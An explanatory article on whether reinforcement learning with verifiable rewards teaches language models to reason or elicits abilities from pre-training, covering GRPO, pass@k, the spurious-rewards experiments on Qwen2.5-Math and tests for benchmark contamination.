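# Whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to reason or brings out what pre-training taught them

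## What a higher score after training can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it in stages, and many now use reinforcement learning in one of the later stages. The model attempts problems, each attempt receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Models usually do better on tests of mathematics and programming after this stage, but researchers disagree about why. Some think reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason, while others think it brings out abilities the model had already picked up from text. The dispute sharpened in 2025, when experiments showed that certain models improve even if their attempts are scored at random.

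A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning because the training taught it to reason, because the training brought out reasoning it had learned in pre-training, or because the model got better only at that test. Telling these explanations apart requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

### What a model has seen before reinforcement learning

Pre-training comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer runs a huge amount of text, mostly web pages, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had gone through about 3.9 trillion tokens by the end of this stage. The institute also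 released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training, so outsiders can study how its abilities grow.

Mid-training continues the same kind of training on a smaller and more selective set of data. For the successor model, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mixture of 100 billion tokens, including 10.7 billion from one synthetic mathematics collection, about 10 billion of code, and another 5 billion from a set of instructions with responses. The stage has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word to an OpenAI job description of mid-2024 and places the stage between pre-training and post-training in both computation and data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) use the word in much the same way in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They pre-trained small models, varied only the mid-training mixture, and then fine-tuned every model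 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a one-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 12% mathematics cut the final prediction error on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851, while a mixture with 5% general instructions left it at 0.942. The fine-tuning used imitation of worked solutions rather than reinforcement learning, but what a model gains from reinforcement learning probably also depends on its earlier training data.

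The base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion. The name can mislead because a base model may already have trained on billions of tokens of worked mathematics, and some experiments start from models that developers have already tuned to follow instructions.

### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems whose answers a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the practice, explains that nobody shows the model how to reach an answer, and the checker grades only the result of each attempt. The older method of learning from human feedback needs people to judge answers and usually a second model to imitate their judgments. A checker removes much of the noise in those judgments, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that successes may be so rare that the model has little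 to learn from.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem from a 2025 American competition that asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The checker checks only this final answer, not the steps leading to it.

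A round of training on this problem begins with sampling. The model writes a group of complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The checker gives 1 to every rollout that ends in 117 and 0 to the others. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and most of the experiments in this dispute use, the comparison gives every rollout an advantage:

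advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. The next round then starts with rollouts from the slightly changed model.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. With eight rollouts and a single success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows the common practice of dropping such groups.

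Two features of this procedure matter for everything that follows. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a sound factorisation loses probability if a slip at the end spoils the answer, and a lucky guess gains it. And training can only strengthen what the model happens to write. (GRPO also limits the size of each change through a device called clipping, and the original version penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.)

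Clay and colleagues tested how much training depends on what the model happens to write, using a deliberately silly task: producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the line in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.3% to only 0.7%, because it produced the line too rarely for training to reinforce it.

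On the competition problem, a version of Qwen2.5-7B tuned to follow instructions started with a success rate of 3.9%, about the same as the successful case with the quotation, but stalled near 10% when only the final answer earned a reward. When Clay and colleagues had a second model award partial credit for five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92%. The starting success rate therefore matters a great deal but doesn't determine the outcome, and rewarding intermediate results can help a model improve when rewarding only the final answer does not. However, the researchers based the partial credit on the known solution and trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the 92% is not evidence about any other problem.

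### Test sets and repeated attempts

Three sets of mathematics problems recur in this research. MATH-500, the main test in most of these experiments, is a public selection of 500 competition-style problems from the larger MATH collection. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are contests for school students. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder exam for students who do well in the AMC, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The two AIME papers set each year have only 30 problems in total, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

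A plain accuracy figure describes one attempt per problem. To measure what a model can do with more attempts, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power 64, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%.

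The measure became standard with Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They drew n answers per problem (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n would include a correct one: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On three of the problems, a single sample from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, 100 samples give roughly a 39% chance of at least one success.

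Two models with the same single-attempt score can have different pass@k scores when k is larger. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to practically 100%, while the second's stays at 50%.

### Measurement error, elicitation or learning

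Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 40% to 60% after RLVR. What happened?

A score may rise after training because of measurement error, without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. The model may have seen the test problems in its training data, which researchers call contamination, and now recall the answers more reliably. Or it may have been able to solve the problems all along but written its answers in a form the marking program did not recognise, until training fixed the form. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) warns in general terms that peculiarities of a training pipeline can raise benchmark results without improving reasoning.

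A higher score may come from elicitation, meaning that the model already had the ability but used it unreliably, and training made it use the ability more often. On the integer-pairs problem, the base model might sometimes spot the factorisation and sometimes start trying out numbers, while the trained model nearly always factors. The higher score may also come from learning, meaning that the base model could not factor at all and the trained model can.

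These readings make different predictions, and most experiments in the field amount to checking one of them.

| Check | Measurement error | Elicitation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test problems | A gain from memorised answers vanishes; a gain from answer format stays | The gain stays | The gain stays, at least on similar problems |
| A better prompt for the base model | Closes the gap if format caused it | Recovers much of the gain without training | Recovers little |
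| Many samples from the base model | Right answers turn up, some of them from memory | Right solutions turn up | Right solutions stay absent |
| Rewards without information | Can produce the gain | Can produce the gain | Should produce little or none |

No single row is enough to settle the question. Testing on fresh problems reveals memorised answers but cannot distinguish elicitation from learning. Drawing many samples can make a base model look more capable than it is, because a program that guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has about a 63% chance of hitting a given AIME answer in a thousand tries. Better prompts can also overstate what the base model already knew, since worked examples may teach as well as elicit.

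Of the four checks, the one with uninformative rewards needs the most care. Researchers call a reward spurious if it has little, no or a negative relation to whether the answer is right. The purest case is a random reward, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as a fair coin toss for each rollout, independent of the problem and the answer. A correct rollout is then as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, and its average advantage is zero. Mao and colleagues prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are right. If a model improves anyway, the improvement must come from something else, such as what the model had already learned or what the training prompts contain.

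Correct rewards may still teach a model something even when random rewards also raise its score. If random rewards raise the score by 15 points and correct rewards raise it by 25, then 15 points were available without grading the model's answers. The other ten may come from learning, or correct rewards may be better at bringing out what the model could already do.

### When a model already has an ability

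Elicitation assumes that the model had the ability before training, but it is hard to define what having an ability means. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, including a correct proof of a hard theorem and a page of nonsense. If any probability above zero counts as having the ability, then every model already has every ability that fits into its output, and learning a new one is impossible by definition. Li and Liu (2026) reject that standard for this reason in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They instead propose "accessible support", meaning the behaviours a model can practically produce on a finite budget.

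A model that solves a problem once in a million samples has a pass@64 of 0.0064% on that problem, and it would need about 690,000 samples for an even chance of at least one success. The solution is in one sense already in the model, but the model produces it too rarely to help anyone who wants the problem solved.

Li and Liu start from a standard form of the problem, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The optimal model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β at 0.05 and rewards of 0 and 1, this favours right answers over wrong ones by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. A one-in-a-million solution would end up with odds of about 485 to 1 in its favour. In theory, then, training only reweights answers the base model could already produce, but it can make a very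 unlikely answer almost certain. In practice, GRPO can only reweight solutions it has sampled, and with 64 rollouts per visit to the problem, it would need about 15,600 visits on average to sample this one once.

So any useful test has to specify how many samples the model gets. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count a problem as beyond a model if none of 128 samples succeeds, which by a common statistical rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 2.3%. They count it as within the model's ability if the rate is at least one in eight.

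By these thresholds, the solution to a whole problem can count as new even when training only elicited steps the model could already do fairly often. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power), far below the lower threshold. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time, which is above the upper threshold.

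Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR creates abilities in this way. A sceptic can answer that a success rate of 0.24% is already above zero. At that rate, 128 samples have about a 27% chance of containing a success, and 1,000 samples have about a 91% chance. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how many samples a model may use before its failure counts as inability.

The budget can also be an amount of training instead of a number of samples. Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's reachability as the best expected performance that a given set of training methods can get from it within a fixed amount of training. Models with the same score can differ sharply in reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems before training, but their best runs under the same training with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

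The difference between elicitation and learning is therefore one of degree. A model that succeeds on one attempt in three clearly has the ability, and a model that fails on all of a hundred thousand attempts lacks it for all practical purposes. In cases between these, a claim of new skill means little unless it comes with the number of samples, or the amount of training, that failed to produce a success.

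### When a gain turns up somewhere else

The same ambiguity affects transfer, a gain on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. Transfer appeared with the first use of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* reports reinforcement learning on questions related to only two English collections, GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and it also rose on two tests in Chinese, from 73.2% to 79.6% on one and from 84.6% to 88.8% on the other.

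One account is that the model learned something about mathematics from the English questions and applied it in Chinese. The other is that it could already do better in both languages, and training strengthened some general habit, such as working step by step to the end and stating a clear answer, which helped wherever a test rewarded it. The DeepSeekMath paper leans towards the second kind of explanation for its gains as a whole, because pass@k on the two English collections had not risen. Chinese and English arithmetic are closely related in any case. It is harder to tell which account is right when training on logic puzzles raises scores in mathematics, or training on mathematics raises scores in programming.

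If training in one domain taught a skill that transferred to a second, the gain in the second domain should depend on correct rewards in the first, and the trained model should solve problems in the second domain that the base model could not solve on a generous, stated budget. If the base model already had the ability, a better prompt in the second domain should produce much of the gain without any training in the first.

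## Random and wrong rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with five different rewards. Three of them either did not depend on whether an answer was correct or rewarded wrong answers, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose under all five. Much of the later work on random rewards responds to this experiment.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics. Many academic groups were using it as their standard starting point for RLVR, so an oddity in this model could affect a large share of the published results. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics questions with known answers. The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per round, without the optional penalty for drifting from the starting model.

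Every reward was either 0 or 1:

- **Correct answer.** A rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer. This is ordinary RLVR.
- **Majority vote.** Before training, the model answers each problem 64 times. Its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong, and a rollout earns 1 for matching it.
- **Format.** A rollout earns 1 if it puts something in the box that the prompt asks for around the final answer. Anything in the box will do.
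- **Incorrect answer.** The researchers took the majority-vote labels, kept only the problems whose label was wrong, and gave 1 to rollouts that matched the wrong label.
- **Coin toss.** A rollout earns 1 with a probability of one half, whatever it contains.

The incorrect reward gives credit for only one wrong answer on each problem, the one the model gives most often before reinforcement learning. Every other answer, including the right one, gets 0. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated parts of the experiment, lists this separately from an "inverted" reward that gives credit for any wrong answer. The difference matters for explaining why the incorrect reward works.

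### The scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect answer | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Coin toss | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Correct rewards raised accuracy by a further 7.7 percentage points, or about 38 of the 500 problems.

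Most of the improvement came within the first 50 steps, though the coin-toss run took longer. The ranking of the weaker rewards depends partly on when training stopped. The format run was at 71.4% at step 150, then lost about eight points in the second half of training. The coin-toss run was at 65.0% at step 150 and still improving.

Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each eventually brought a gain of 15 to 20 points. The gain at 0.001 is surprising because, with 16 rollouts per problem, more than 98% of groups receive only zeros and so produce no update, which leaves about one useful problem per round. A probability of zero changed nothing, since GRPO makes no update when every reward in a group is the same.

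Results on the harder AIME exams differed by year. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and coin-toss rewards each added about ten. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards gave clearly the largest gain, and the others changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers warn that on such short exams, differences below about two points may mean nothing even after averaging eight attempts per problem, but the contrast between the two years is larger than that. They guess that the 2025 problems are less similar to Qwen's pre-training data, so spurious rewards had less to bring out. The same contrast would appear if Qwen had memorised problems from the older exam.

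### The same rewards on other models

If random rewards raised every model's score, the likely cause would be the training set-up. For example, any training might help a model finish its answers. To check this, Shao and colleagues ran the five rewards on ten models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, two of the general-purpose Qwen2.5, four versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two versions of OLMo 2.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss, which helped small models less reliably. Outside the Qwen family, the spurious rewards nearly always failed to help. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but stayed roughly flat under the spurious ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8%, gained a little over seven points from each informative reward, and lost up to 11.5 points under the others.

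So the gain depends on something already present in the Qwen models before reinforcement learning. Models from the same family behaved alike, which led the researchers to suspect the pre-training data. That seems likely, but the comparison can't establish it because the families also differ in design, later training and starting score. A model that starts out solving only 9% of the problems may have less ability for reinforcement learning to bring out.

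Two methods that other groups had recently proposed also worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the other models. One trains on a single example, and the other, test-time reinforcement learning, uses the model's own majority vote on the test questions as the label. Two Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved, even with correct rewards. The researchers think those models had already gained all they could from this kind of training.

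### Python that nobody runs

The researchers read the answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 2 gave before training to find out what the Qwen model had that OLMo 2 lacked. The Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. The researchers call this code reasoning.

One problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model writes a short program that applies the distance formula, then writes 10.816653826391969 as the program's output. It generates this number token by token, without running the program, and the number is correct to 14 decimal places. The model then works out the exact form, 3√13, and gives that as its answer.

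The model's habit of writing code seems to depend on how the problem is worded. When asked for the base-six form of 999, it wrote a conversion program and predicted a slightly wrong output, 4323 instead of 4343. With 1000 in place of 999, it wrote much the same program and got the answer right. But when the researchers rephrased the original question as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model wrote no code, worked through the divisions in words and found 4343. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the pre-training data contained many mathematics problems with code-assisted solutions, and that the model writes code when a question resembles those problems. The examples suggest this, but there are too few of them to prove it.

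Writing code went with very different success rates in different models:

| Model before training | Answers containing Python | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The Qwen2.5-Math models did far better with code than without it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 almost always wrote code and did worse with it. However, OLMo 2's 40% accuracy without code is based on only about ten answers. The Llama models, the OLMo 2 base model and the smallest Qwen2.5 wrote no code.

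During training, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained Python rose along with its accuracy. Under most rewards, the share reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under the coin-toss reward, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards, however, it rose sharply at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary prose.

### Which answers improved

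The researchers sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code or prose before training and after 150 steps. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from prose to code. That average hides a wide spread. Multiplying the size of each group by its change in accuracy gives the net number of extra problems solved:

| Reward | Prose to code | Code both times | Code to prose | Prose both times | Total |
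|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 36 | 14 | 32 | 62 | 144 |
| Majority vote | 68 | 24 | 14 | 29 | 135 |
| Incorrect answer | 71 | 28 | 4 | 18 | 121 |
| Format | 83 | 21 | −2 | 8 | 110 |
| Coin toss | 64 | −9 | 7 | 16 | 78 |

Under the coin toss, the switch to code accounts for 64 of the 78 extra problems solved, or 82%. Under correct rewards it accounts for only a quarter, and the largest contribution comes from problems that the model answered in prose both before and after training. On problems where the model used code both times, the coin toss lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, while correct rewards raised accuracy on comparable problems from 63.6% to 72.1%. By this breakdown, correct rewards also made the model more accurate when it didn't switch formats, which the coin toss mostly did not do.

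On the problems where the model switched from prose to code during training with coin-toss rewards, its accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, higher than on the problems where it had used code all along. The model had therefore done poorly on these problems because it used prose, not because they were harder.

Repetition may have caused part of the failure. The Qwen2.5-Math models were more likely than Llama or OLMo 2 to repeat themselves, though their answers with code often did not have this problem. When Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any rollout that did not repeat a string more than ten times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models gained little or got worse. Code may therefore help partly by keeping the model from repeating itself before it reaches an answer, as well as by organising the calculation.

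### Encouraging code and forbidding it

To test whether the rise in code caused the rise in accuracy, the researchers manipulated the model's use of code directly. They first did this without any training, by making every answer open with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Normal prompt | Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
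| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 21.4% | 18.6% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards. By the standard of elicitation, this is strong evidence that the model already had much of the ability. Some of the 15 points may come simply from changing the prompt, since this model's score also moves a great deal with prompts that have nothing to do with code. The explanation fits Qwen2.5-1.5B less well, because that model's score rose by ten points even though it never wrote code unprompted.

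A second intervention avoids the problem with prompts. The researchers trained the models with a reward of 1 for any rollout containing the word "python" and 0 for the rest. After 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the opening sentence, while other models improved little. A reward that ignored whether the answer was correct could therefore raise the mathematics score of a model that already wrote good code.

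The researchers then tried the reverse, combining existing rewards with a ban on code. A rollout earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

- The format reward no longer improved the model. Its gain apparently needed the code.
- The incorrect reward raised MATH-500 as much as before. Its gains on AMC and AIME shrank but did not disappear.
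- Correct rewards still brought gains too, so they also had a route that did not run through code.

Banning code helped models that wrote bad code. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 lost accuracy under the plain format and incorrect rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when those rewards excluded code. This fits the idea that a reward works by shifting a model between ways of answering it already has, which can raise or lower its accuracy.

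Together, the interventions make a good case that more code can raise Qwen2.5-Math's score, and that the format reward works mainly by increasing code. It is less certain that code explains the gain from the coin-toss reward. Researchers can't ban code under a purely random reward, because a reward that depends on the absence of code is no longer random. The evidence for the coin toss is therefore limited to the opening sentence, the reward for "python" and the breakdown of switched answers. And if the incorrect reward can do as well on MATH-500 without code, some other change in the model's answers must be able to produce the same gain. The researchers suggest less repetition as a candidate, and present code reasoning as a case study, not the whole explanation.

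*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also improved a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, Operation and Counterfactual, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training. Spurious rewards can therefore raise scores without code, and in models other than Qwen.

### How a wrong label can help

A reward for wrong answers brought a larger gain than a random reward, even though it never rewarded the right answer on the problems it used. Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain this.

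The first explanation is that many wrong labels are close to the correct answer. On the competition problem about pairs of integers, a model that factors the equation but forgets that it counted (0, 0) twice will answer 118 instead of 117. If 118 is its most common answer, the incorrect reward rewards 118, which reinforces the factoring and counting as well as the final mistake. A rollout that never finds the factors, or goes off track and stops, gets no reward. On a new problem, the stronger habit of factoring may help more than the mistake hurts.

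The other hypothesis is that the incorrect reward partly acts as a format reward. To match even an incorrect label, a rollout has to reach an answer and state it where the marking program can find it. Slides on the project, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), add another reason: a few of the "wrong" labels were variants of the correct answer that the program had failed to recognise.

Results from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B support the idea that wrong labels carry useful information. This model did better without code, and it wrote less code when trained with the incorrect reward, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more. In each case the wrong labels pushed the model towards the method that worked better for it. A reward unrelated to the quality of the reasoning would not be expected to do this. *Mirage or Method?* found a similar divide on logic puzzles. On one set, correct rewards cut Qwen2.5-7B's code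 use from 89.1 to 12.4, while random rewards left it at 94.2 and format rewards at 96.7.

If wrong labels favour sound reasoning over poor reasoning, a model could in principle learn something new from them, so the 24.1-point gain from training on them may not come only from abilities the model already had. Random rewards give clearer evidence for elicitation because a coin toss cannot favour a rollout for the quality of its reasoning.

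### The conclusions of 2025 and 2026

The numbers for coin-toss and correct rewards were the same in both versions of the paper, but the explanation became more definite. In their June 2025 abstract, Shao and colleagues wrote that RLVR must "somehow" be bringing out reasoning from pre-training, and left the exact mechanism to future work. The body of the paper already proposed that GRPO's clipping favours what the model already tends to do. In their February 2026 abstract, they gave clipping as the explanation and code reasoning as an example of what it amplifies. Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping alone can supply a learning signal, and *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of faulty rewards, still treats the cause as open.

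The two versions also differ in how far they generalise. In 2025 the researchers saw their results as support for the broad hypothesis that RLVR, at least with the computing power of open research projects, triggers abilities a model already has rather than teaching new ones. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, explained the qualification about computing power in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects. He took the results as strong support for the elicitation view, but expected reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to teach new behaviour. He guessed that OpenAI spent 1–3% of its computing power for o1 on post-training, and 10–30% for o3.

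The 2026 abstract makes the narrower, more defensible claim that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving capability. It leaves open what correct rewards do. The 2025 paper itself suggested that the model was learning "real knowledge" from correct rewards, because its prose solutions improved while its use of code declined. But training could also have improved those solutions by eliciting what the model already knew, and MATH-500 scores from single attempts cannot distinguish the two explanations.

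Both versions advise researchers to test new methods on several families of models. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also recommends spurious rewards as a routine control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would mean comparing a new method's score on MATH-500 with the 70.8% the model reaches after training with coin-toss rewards, as well as with the 49.4% it scores before reinforcement learning.

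## Test problems the model had already seen

Spurious rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more on AIME 2024 than on the newer AIME 2025, perhaps because the model had read the older problems and their solutions during pre-training. If so, random rewards could have raised its score by making it recall answers more reliably, without improving its reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* compares this explanation with the alternative that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit even from noisy training.

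### Finishing a problem from its opening words

Qwen's pre-training data is not public, so outsiders can't search it for test problems. The researchers used two indirect measures instead. They gave a model the first part of a test problem, then checked whether it wrote the rest word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer. For the main results, the model always produced its most probable next token.

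One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question about divisors and answered that.

Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. The researchers repeated the test on other sets, including MinervaMath, which has 272 problems from 2022, and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which has 100.

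| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B restores the last 40% | Llama 3.1 8B restores the last 40% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers, full text | Answers, first 60% | Answers, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
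| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it saw all of each problem's text or only the first 40%. On the 2025 AIME, it answered five correctly with the full text and none with 60% or less. Lucky guesses are rare on these exams, so the 2024 result suggests that the model had already seen some of the problems.

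Llama 3.1 8B's score of 2.4% on truncated problems is weak evidence about memory, because under the same conditions it answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly with the full text. Its instruction-tuned version is a better control. That model answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the problems cut to 60%, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. Some answers can apparently be guessed from an incomplete problem, but far too few to explain Qwen's result.

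A model can score low on these measures even if it saw the problems in training. Putting the truncated problems in Qwen's official chat template, which presents the text as a user's message, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer rate at 60% from 53.6% to 20.2%. The newer Qwen3-8B restored 32.0% of the problems as a base model but only 5.8% after its later training. Learning to reply to requests may just have made the model less likely to continue an unfinished text, and the later training probably did not erase its memory of the problems.

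The results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500, but they do not show that memorization caused the gains from random rewards.

### Arithmetic from a random generator

To test that, the researchers needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions and called the resulting test RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes built from them. It then repeatedly joins two shorter expressions with a randomly chosen plus, minus, times or division sign. The full collection has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is:

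45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model will rarely get every digit of such a number right, so the usual all-or-nothing reward would give it almost nothing to learn from. The researchers instead rewarded closeness. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the reward was:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero. In the example above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8500 earns about 0.495, because it loses the full half point for being off by more than 1 but almost nothing for its relative error of 1%.

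The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and passed the best score the starting model reached in 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-step problems, and these gains faded on the ten-step problems. The researchers attributed the gains to format learning. With an inverted reward, which favours wrong answers over right ones, performance collapsed quickly.

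The problems were new, so the gain from correct rewards can't be recall of stored answers. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model lacked the ability to solve them.

### Why the clean test does not isolate memory

The researchers concluded that contamination was the main cause of Qwen's gains from spurious rewards. They reasoned that if strong mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should also help on problems the model had not already seen.

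But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in much more than whether the model has seen the problems. A MATH-500 problem requires the model to understand a question and choose a method, while a RandomCalculation problem gives the whole calculation and requires a long chain of exact arithmetic. The training problems also changed from competition mathematics to generated expressions, and the scoring changed from right or wrong to how close the answer was.

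Because of these differences, elicitation could also explain the result. On MATH-500, random rewards could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by shifting its reasoning from prose to code. If the model has no similarly underused method for a ten-step calculation, random rewards have no method to bring out, whether or not the problems are new.

A cleaner experiment would keep the training the same and test on new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closer to this than RandomCalculation does, and the small gains there support the contamination explanation. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and they may be harder for reasons other than being new.

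The researchers also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They took this as a sign that the model was retrieving stored solutions. But correct rewards produced a similar contrast, with 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on RandomCalculation, so the pattern is not specific to random rewards. A model may also write much the same solution twice because it finds a problem easy.

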